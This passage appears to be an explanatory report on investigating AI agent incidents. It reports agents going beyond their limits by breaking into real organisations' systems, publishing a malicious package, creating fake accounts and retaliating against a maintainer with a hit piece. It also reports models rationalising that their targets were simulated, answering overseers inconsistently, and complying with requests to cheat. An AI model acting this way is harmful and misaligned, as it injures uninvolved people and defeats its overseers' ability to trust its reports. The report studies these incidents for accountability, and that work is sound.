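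Hugging Face published a much fuller technical timeline on 28 July. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, that OpenAI had not yet publicly explained how the agents escaped their test environment.

Server logs can also suggest connections that may not exist. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and set up a web proxy on the site. Hugging Face could have seen this as preparation for what happened in July. OpenAI says the activity happened in an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a link. But the research model was in training while agents had such access, so an indirect link is possible.

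### Traces left by unknown agents

Hugging Face eventually learned whose agents had attacked it. *Incident Investigations*, a series by the nonprofit research organisation Transluce, includes cases from September and October 2026 in which the model and operator are still unknown. Several involve urlquery, a public service that opens web addresses on request and publishes a report on each one. An agent can use it to reach a page indirectly, and the report stays online.

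In one case, something used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, and in one run it split its code across 42 web addresses. The work matched a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used AI benchmark, so the agent was probably trying to answer it, and the published question could be used in place of the lost instruction. Without that match, the split code could have looked like an attempt to hide malicious software. In another case, an agent seems to have searched five historical newspaper archives through urlquery. Without a matching benchmark question, Transluce describes this only as a possible new task.

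Even a good match doesn't show who set the task or whether their instructions allowed or forbade such workarounds. The Erroll Garner question could have come from a developer testing a model, a company training one or a hobbyist. Transluce also reports that agents appear to have used aggressive techniques to get data from US and Canadian government websites. The data was already public, so the agents were more likely collecting information for a task than stealing secrets. But that doesn't show whether anyone had told them to ignore the sites' restrictions.

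### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code, and the agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. At first nobody knew who ran the agent or what instructions it had.

Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records on GitHub, the site where it had submitted its code. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence of automation, but someone could still have told the agent to retaliate. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but thought the pattern mostly reflected when people in the US were awake, because the agent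 was often replying to them.

The agent's own account didn't help much. It said its operator had told it only after the incident to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers, but it also said it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

The operator then came forward anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about the disclosure. The operator called the project a social experiment and said they sent the agent only short replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read the agent's post before it went up. Their statement also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the word "not" is missing, but the literal wording is close to an admission of directing the agent.

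The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also included an instruction not to be an asshole, and nothing in it mentioned attacking anyone. These instructions make the post less surprising but don't fully explain it.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had written it or prompted it by hand. The agent had produced long posts too quickly for a person, and in a different style from the operator's. But the operator was anonymous, could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and provided no logs to check.

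The agent had posted its own copy of SOUL.md, which matched the operator's except that the last several lines were missing. The operator could also post to the agent's blog, so the match may not be independent confirmation. The missing lines include a statement that the file is the agent's to evolve, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

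An edit history of the file might have settled this. But Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider would have seen everything the agent read.

### Separating people from agents by timing

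Shambaugh's 5% drew partly on a study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh described as finding that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. The study, by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured something narrower. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

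CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Another 46,094, or 82% of all authors, posted too rarely to classify, so the human-influenced group was less than 10% of all authors. "Human-influenced" means that somebody may have prompted the agent, not that a person wrote its posts.

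Li also traced six themes that made headlines, including a new religion and hostility to humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first agent to post anti-human content was in the middle group. Li still attributed the theme to people, because its share of posts fell about sevenfold after an outage that forced operators to log their agents in again. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested, also fell about fourfold, further than three of the themes Li attributed to people. A fall after the outage is therefore not a reliable sign that people were behind a theme.

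Li had no verified examples of either kind of agent and relied mainly on the outage to check the method. In the first six hours after Moltbook returned, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had come back first. But Li also says scheduled agents resumed before people did, to explain why regular agents were common from 3 to 6 February. These explanations conflict, which makes the outage a weak test.

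The outage could also have distorted the classification. Li puts its length at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted every four hours for 14 days, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of 1.02, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the outage.

The archived instruction files show another likely source of error. On 5 February, during Li's study, Moltbook began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. If an agent posted at every check-in for five days before the change and five days after it, the intervals between its posts would have a CoV of 1.24, even if no human intervened.

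*Autoreflection* (2026) argues that irregular timing can't prove that a person was involved, although very regular timing can prove automation. An agent's timing may be irregular because it responds to a mention, retries a failed request, or stops when its owner closes a laptop. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own Moltbook agents on a 20-minute schedule, but had to restart some sessions by hand and sometimes changed how often the agents ran. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study. Many of these agents left less than a minute between actions, so people were probably not prompting each one.

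*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and the agents' profile disclosures that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. Neither this estimate nor Li's 54.8% is backed by verified examples, so the gap between them mainly shows how uncertain both are.

Even perfect timing data would not reveal what an agent's instructions contained. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), operators set their agents' beliefs and posting rules in configuration files, and harmful posts may come from those files. An agent that published a hostile manifesto exactly every four hours would count as autonomous under Li's method, even if its operator had written the hostility into SOUL.md.

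## Testing explanations by replaying and editing transcripts

When the text an agent read survives and its model still runs, an investigator can test an explanation by experiment. They load the transcript up to a chosen step, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it takes the same action. They then edit the text before that step and count again. Researchers call this *resampling*. The effect of an edit on an action a is

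Δ = P(a | H′) − P(a | H)

where H is the context the agent really had and H′ is the edited version. In the contract case, the investigator would delete the planted line and see whether the assistant still sent the file. If it did so in 80% of reruns with the line and 2% without it, Δ would be −78 percentage points, and the line would be a cause of the email. AttriGuard makes a similar comparison with a single rerun, because a live defence has to decide quickly. An investigator can afford hundreds, and can edit the instructions or the agent's own reasoning as well as the tool outputs.

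The most detailed published example concerns the Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic explained these incidents in July and revised its explanation in September, partly because of experiments like these.

### Two explanations of the Claude break-ins

Each model had to retrieve a secret string from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the exercise was a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left the internet accessible, and the prompt did not specify which systems were off limits.

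| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What it wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one company that installed it | They were simulated | The session timed out |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into a company's system after its assigned target shut down | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped its attack |
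| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | They belonged to the exercise | It ran out of tokens, having tried eight times to give up |

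In July, Anthropic wrote that the prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' own aims and conduct). It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without being asked.

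In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now blamed biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). It also admitted that its July claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong, because they rested only on the models' own statements. It still found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the assigned task.

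If the models attacked because they wrongly believed their targets were not real, a model that comes to suspect the targets are real should hold back. A reckless model should continue while it is in doubt and stop only once it is sure they are real. A model that wanted to harm outsiders would continue even then. The original transcripts could not fully distinguish these explanations because nobody had varied what the models knew.

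### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic's investigators first read what the models wrote before each action. In 72% of cases, Mythos 5 described its tool results as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not consider whether they were real. It clearly identified them as real in only three cases (about 1%). In one of these cases, it noticed that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet. One step later, it wrote that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

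This reasoning led Anthropic to its July explanation. But a chain of thought is also text that the model produces, and it may leave out what determined the model's choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for treating a chain of thought as a faithful explanation. The written steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must be sound by the relevant standards of reasoning.

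Models often fail these conditions. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, researchers added a suggested answer to a question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its working looked like a normal derivation, but analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value to fit. Mythos 5 may similarly have settled on the attack and then found reasons to call the target simulated.

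These were older models, and Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that hint experiments can overstate the problem. Barez and colleagues also don't recommend ignoring chains of thought. A chain that omits a mental shortcut is incomplete but can still be useful once checked, while one that rationalises a choice gives the wrong cause. An investigator might reasonably give more weight to a passage that counts against the action than to one that excuses it. Mythos 5's statement that a real attack would be unacceptable is fairly good evidence that it could see the objection. Its later statements that everything was fake are weaker evidence that it had answered the objection.

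### Showing the evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly identified only 1% as real during the run. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about its context during the run prevented it from doing so.

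However, the comparison exaggerates the bias. The separate copies saw no earlier context, so they did not know that the prompt had ruled out internet access. An agent that knew this should need stronger evidence to believe otherwise. The copies were also answering a direct question, while Mythos 5 could ignore the issue. A fairer test would include the original prompt with each output and ask the same question in both conditions.

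Still, the prompt does not justify a run this long. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation. After seven independent outputs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should think the real internet is more likely. The best counterargument is that the outputs are not independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. The research model reached this conclusion. But a perfect replica is an extraordinary thing to assume for a test, and an agent that uses this assumption to justify an attack should look for ways to disprove it.

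The research model ran tests to determine whether the system was real, using about 50,000 tokens. It interpreted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulation, while a separate copy interpreted 66% as signs of a real system. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast for the real internet. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays, so the original mistake was typical of the model in that situation.

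Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in an exercise. Anthropic calls this negligent as well as biased, because Mythos 5 had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which few exercises would require.

### Asking the model questions

An investigator can also cut a transcript off partway, insert a question from a human and read the model's reply. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went online around action 1,400.

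Evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating meanwhile, so the answers should have moved in the opposite direction. This may be because the model had by then read hundreds of its own statements that everything was simulated. The effect of *compaction*, in which a summary replaces most of an agent's long context, gives this explanation some support. Acknowledgements jumped from near zero to about 40% after the second compaction, but they had fallen after the first, so removing old text does not always help.

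The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with humans, though it calls the effect small. The increase might also mean that the model speculates more when it thinks a note is private.

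Sometimes Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it changed its answer and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed. That seems right, but neither answer has to be a deliberate lie. The model may have had no settled estimate and given whichever number suited the latest question.

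Questioning Opus 4.7 revealed a different problem. The model said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It had therefore never examined its belief that it was authorised.

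The research model admitted at least some bias in all of its answers, and in 28% it went on to conclude that the environment was real. But in a published example, the question already included the claim that the model was explaining away inconvenient evidence, and models often agree with accusations. A useful control would be to make the same accusation at a point where the model's reasoning had been fair. If it admitted bias there too, its admissions would be weak evidence of bias.

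Even a candid answer comes from an interrupted copy of the agent, and the interruption changes its context. Anthropic found that an open question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a pointed question about the internet.

### Changing the evidence before Mythos 5 acted

Resampling can test an explanation without relying on the model to explain itself. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still exploring the network, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package plan. Anthropic edited the preceding text to contain signs of either a real or a simulated internet, such as genuine or fake security certificates, then let the model take five turns.

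At action 67, signs of a real internet increased how often Mythos 5 said the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns whether the signs pointed to a real internet, a simulated one or neither. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

If the attacks had depended on the false belief, weakening that belief should have reduced them. It did not, which is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. This result does not show that the model believed its target was real, because saying that something might be real is compatible with thinking it probably isn't. But an agent that recognises a serious risk to strangers and goes ahead anyway is consciously disregarding that risk, which is close to the legal meaning of recklessness.

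Anthropic then added one line to a tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation or replica. In the reruns, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. An agent that wanted to harm real people would have had no reason to switch to a simulated target, so this result is evidence against a harmful aim.

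The line was also unusual, since ordinary servers don't include a statement that they are not replicas. Mythos 5 may have taken it as an instruction from whoever was running the exercise and obeyed it. The experiment therefore shows that the line was enough to stop the model, but not whether the model stopped because it was certain about the facts or because the line looked like a warning.

Another test added a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

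| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Neither the reminder nor the model changed between the rows, but three turns of the model's own continued activity undid more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. This makes it harder to say what an agent "knew", because Mythos 5 had the rule in its context in every row except the last. An investigator who finds a prohibition in an agent's context should check how far back it was before concluding that the agent defied it.

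### When the other models stopped

The July account described the research model's decision to stop as a sign of better judgement. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model at the moment it recognised the real company and letting it take up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

The figure fell to 0% when Anthropic changed the company's name and other details to look fictional. It also fell to 0% when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, and rose to 100% with a statement that the situation was real. A neutral opening gave 14%, so adding any text may have had some effect. The model could act on the belief that its target was real, but it rarely formed that belief from the evidence alone.

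With a 5.5% chance of stopping per ten actions, the model might still have stopped before long. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic says it does not know which is closer to the truth.

Another edit to the instructions allowed the research model to end a broken task without penalty. In every rerun from the point where it found that its target had gone down, the model quit within four turns. When the reruns started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, only 40% ended with it quitting within ten turns. The attack therefore depended partly on instructions that gave the model no acceptable way to fail, which an investigator who looked only for harmful instructions would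 have missed.

Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, so Anthropic separated evidence about reality from evidence about permission:

| Text added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Reruns in which it accessed the company's system | Reruns in which it altered data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
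| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. This supports the view that a mistaken belief was part of the explanation, but the model had done almost nothing to check that belief. It raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. In legal terms, this looks more like negligence about permission, while Mythos 5's conduct looks more like recklessness about harm. To the affected companies, both would have looked like deliberate intrusions.

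### A second laboratory replays Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model had no misleading statement about access to rely on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone with no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to push for the code to be approved. It referred to the people it targeted as "personas".

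Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted this run from a compaction summary written just before the attack. They added up to 16 facts to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. For each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns in some runs, with another program simulating the tool outputs, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

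With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

The position of the information may explain much of the difference between this result and Anthropic's, in which one unambiguous line stopped the original plan every time. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of earlier work, where the model's later activity could outweigh it, as it outweighed the scope reminder. In both studies, a prohibition stopped the models more reliably than facts from which they would have had to infer that they should stop.

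Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model's answers under questioning are therefore a poor guide to what it had in mind while working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

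The AISI researchers also examined Mythos 5's arguments. Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so its presence isn't evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should also produce some mistakes in the other direction, so this pattern is better evidence of bias than any single bad argument, provided the researchers looked equally hard for errors on both sides.

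### Reading the model's activations

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If they reliably showed what a model took to be true, an investigator could compare that with what it wrote. To make this comparison, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into a paragraph of English, and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

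The autoencoder gave some indication that the environment was real at 44 (19%) of the 234 points where Mythos 5 explicitly called it simulated. For instance, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the translation described a real page having loaded. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model expressed neither kind of doubt in its text at those points.

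This could mean that Mythos 5 privately suspected the truth, but autoencoders can generate false details, and "real" might mean only that the page worked. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate of the same signal in exercises that really were simulated. Anthropic describes the evidence as weak and inconclusive by itself.

The evidence of rationalisation is weaker still. In 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 told investigators that its actions were harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly described the answer as a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this may just be an accurate description of the text, since the model was arguing that it could continue. For the research model, the same kind of description appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task. It did not reliably appear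 in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison is useful, but ten cases are too few to support a claim about what the model knew.

Anthropic's investigators trust chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. However, resampling has an advantage for testing whether a model's stated belief was genuine. A model can misreport its belief in its chain of thought or its answers, but if investigators change the supposed reason for an action and the model still takes that action, the result is harder to explain if the belief was genuine.

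### Looking for the same bias elsewhere

To test whether Mythos 5 also shows biased reasoning in other situations, Anthropic built 12 scenarios meant to bring it out and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with about 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. But several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5, so biased reasoning alone does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved worst in replications of the attacks.

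Some of the false belief may have a less sinister source in training. Many training exercises are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right, and it may assume the same whenever it is unsure. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated.

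Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released a version trained without them, partly because staff found it more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on the bias scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. An investigator with only the incident transcript could have established that the model reasoned badly, but not that its training had made this more likely.

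### Which tests needed the stored tool outputs

Most of these methods depend on having the exact text that the tools returned:

| Test | What would have been possible without stored tool outputs |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The reading itself, but no check on whether the model had interpreted the evidence fairly |
| Judging each output out of context | Nothing |
| Asking questions partway through | Only questions to a model with holes in its context, which might answer differently |
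| Resampling with edited evidence or reminders | Only reruns from an invented context |
| Reading activations | Nothing, unless someone had saved the activations during the run |

An investigator who had a log of actions and reasoning but no tool outputs would have seen Mythos 5 state hundreds of times that its targets were simulated. They could not have measured the gap between 79% and 1%, or shown that the model took the same action even when its stated belief changed, so the July explanation would have been hard to challenge.

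The AISI experiment needed less text to start from because a compaction summary had already replaced most of the earlier context. But the tool simulator relied on details from the original transcripts to make its replies realistic. A summary can also omit whatever the agent did not consider important, including evidence it ignored.

### What a replay cannot reproduce

A replayed agent soon takes an action that the original did not, so another model has to invent an output that the transcript doesn't contain. If the invented output is unconvincing, the agent may realise that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replay, but they think this may be partly because it suspected that it was in an alignment evaluation. Replay can therefore make a model look worse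 than it is if the model thinks nothing is at stake, or better than it is if the model thinks somebody is watching.

Starting a replay midway also carries over what the agent had already done. A model may continue an attack because the transcript shows it attacking, even if it would rarely have started one. To avoid this, Anthropic ran 150 simulations per model from start to finish, using exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake.

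Language models' outputs are also partly random, so replaying a transcript can help estimate how often a model would act in a certain way, but it cannot show why the model did so on one occasion. For example, the research model's original decision to stop belongs to the 5.5%, and no number of reruns will show why it stopped that time.

The rates depend on definitions. Two experiments reran the Mythos 5 transcript from the same step. In unedited reruns, one counted actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, while the other found that the model went ahead about 77% of the time. The experiments ran for different numbers of turns and measured different things. In both, an AI grader did the counting, and people could check only a sample. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient usually distorts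 both conditions in the same way.

Investigators can't run these tests once the original model is unavailable, as METR found with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Substituting a similar model is risky. At the step where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it declined to go ahead in about 23% of reruns, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined in every rerun. An investigator who had only Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 would have concluded that the transcript was very unlikely to lead to an attack.

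Anthropic itself has done most of the published work on its four incidents, and AISI's study covers a different incident. METR is to investigate those four incidents and is also receiving AISI's transcripts, but it does not appear to have published findings on either as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review by three METR researchers, is based only on that risk report and does not test the transcripts.

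## Assigning responsibility when the record is missing

When an agent causes harm and nobody stored what it read, each party can blame something the missing text might have contained. In the contract case, the action log fits three different accounts. The user can point out that they asked only for a summary, and say the assistant acted on its own. The operator can say an outsider planted an instruction in the inbox. The developer can say the model works properly and the operator's system prompt or permissions caused the leak.

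The parties' accounts of an incident may all be partly true. For example, a planted instruction can cause an assistant to leak a contract only if the model obeys it and the operator lets the assistant email attachments to strangers. A party can therefore avoid responsibility without lying, by naming a real cause and leaving out its own part.

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault, so an operator can blame an attacker or the developer.

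Missing inputs can also lead people to blame the wrong party. If the operator had told the assistant to copy every contract to an outside archive, the supplier would see an email from the user's account and blame the user. If a line in white text had prompted the email, someone who read only the visible messages would blame the agent. And if the user had saved a careless standing instruction in the assistant's notes weeks earlier, the leak could look like a fault in the developer's model. Hugging Face made a similar mistake when it guessed from its own logs what kind of model had attacked it.

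| Claim | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| User: the assistant acted on its own | The full request, the assistant's saved notes and everything it read that morning |
| Operator: an outsider planted an instruction | The messages in the form the assistant received them, and the mail server's record of who sent them |
| Developer: the operator's setup caused the leak | The system prompt and permissions in force at the time, and reruns under a standard setup |
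| Supplier: the user ordered it | The user's requests in this and earlier sessions, and the operator's system prompt |
| User's employer: the developer's model is faulty | The complete input, and reruns without the operator's instructions and the user's saved notes |
| Outside critic: the agent wanted to leak contracts | The complete input, and reruns without any request for the contract |

The party that holds these records often has a stake in the answer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler raises this problem about the Claude break-ins, where Anthropic held the main evidence. At least some of the affected companies learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. But Anthropic had kept the tool outputs, so its later experiments could overturn its own July account, in which it had mostly blamed the test setup.

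### Vague goals and deniability

A person can also create deniability in advance by giving an agent a vague goal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can do this. In their first study, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and ten sixes would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways:

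| Method | What the participant had to specify | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | The number for each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | The number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Which of three sets of examples the machine should learn from: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

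In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues predicted that honesty would be lowest when people delegated through training data or goals, because these methods let them get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Deniability is a plausible explanation, but the studies did not measure it directly. Honesty also fell, unexpectedly, when people had to write explicit rules, which left them little to deny. If people wanted deniability, they should have delegated more often when the method was vague, but about half delegated regardless of the method.

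The 15% may also exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A participant who chose at random would have had a 14% chance of picking it. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

Operators usually instruct agents in ordinary language, and a third study that tested such instructions found less dramatic results. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for human and AI agents. The writers described 25% of the instructions as asking for cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. Independent readers put the share at 40%. The writers may have understated what they were asking for, or the readers may have read too much into ambiguous wording. Either way, an investigator needs the exact text of an instruction as well as its writer's account of it.

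The agents differed much more than the instructions did. When asked to cheat as much as possible, four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar income-tax reporting task. Köbis and colleagues found that human agents complied only about 25–40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and current ones may refuse more often. Human employees can also testify later about a dishonest request, whereas with an AI agent, the stored instruction may be the only evidence of one.

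The lack of an explicit order therefore doesn't clear the person who set the goal. If the operator in the contract case had told the assistant to "keep deals moving at any cost", the investigator should ask whether a leak was foreseeable. The experiments show that many people will exploit a vague goal when the stakes are a few cents, but they cannot show that this operator did so.

### Lost evidence in US courts

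In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the rule and the official committee note that explains it. A judge can act only if three conditions hold:

1. The party should have kept the record because it was in a lawsuit or could foresee one.
2. It lost the record because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it.
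3. Nobody can restore or replace the record.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The judge may order harsher measures only after finding that the party that lost the record intended to deprive the other side of it. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to that party, or may decide the case against that party. Even gross negligence does not justify them, because a record lost through carelessness might have helped either side. Grimm (2015) notes in *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* that the rule creates no duty to preserve anything. That duty comes from earlier case law.

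Suppose the supplier sues the operator, whose system deletes its logs after 30 days. If the supplier first complains on day 40, and the operator had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule does not apply. If the supplier complains on day 10 and the operator lets the deletion run, the operator has probably failed to take reasonable steps. Even then, the rule may not apply if the emails survive in the user's mailbox and the same software can extract their text again.

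If the log cannot be recovered, the judge could let the jury hear how it disappeared, or exclude a specific piece of the operator's evidence. The committee note warns judges not to use such measures to block a party's central defence, so the operator could probably still argue that an outsider planted an instruction. But if the operator let the log disappear to keep it from the supplier, the judge could tell the jury to presume that it contained no such instruction.

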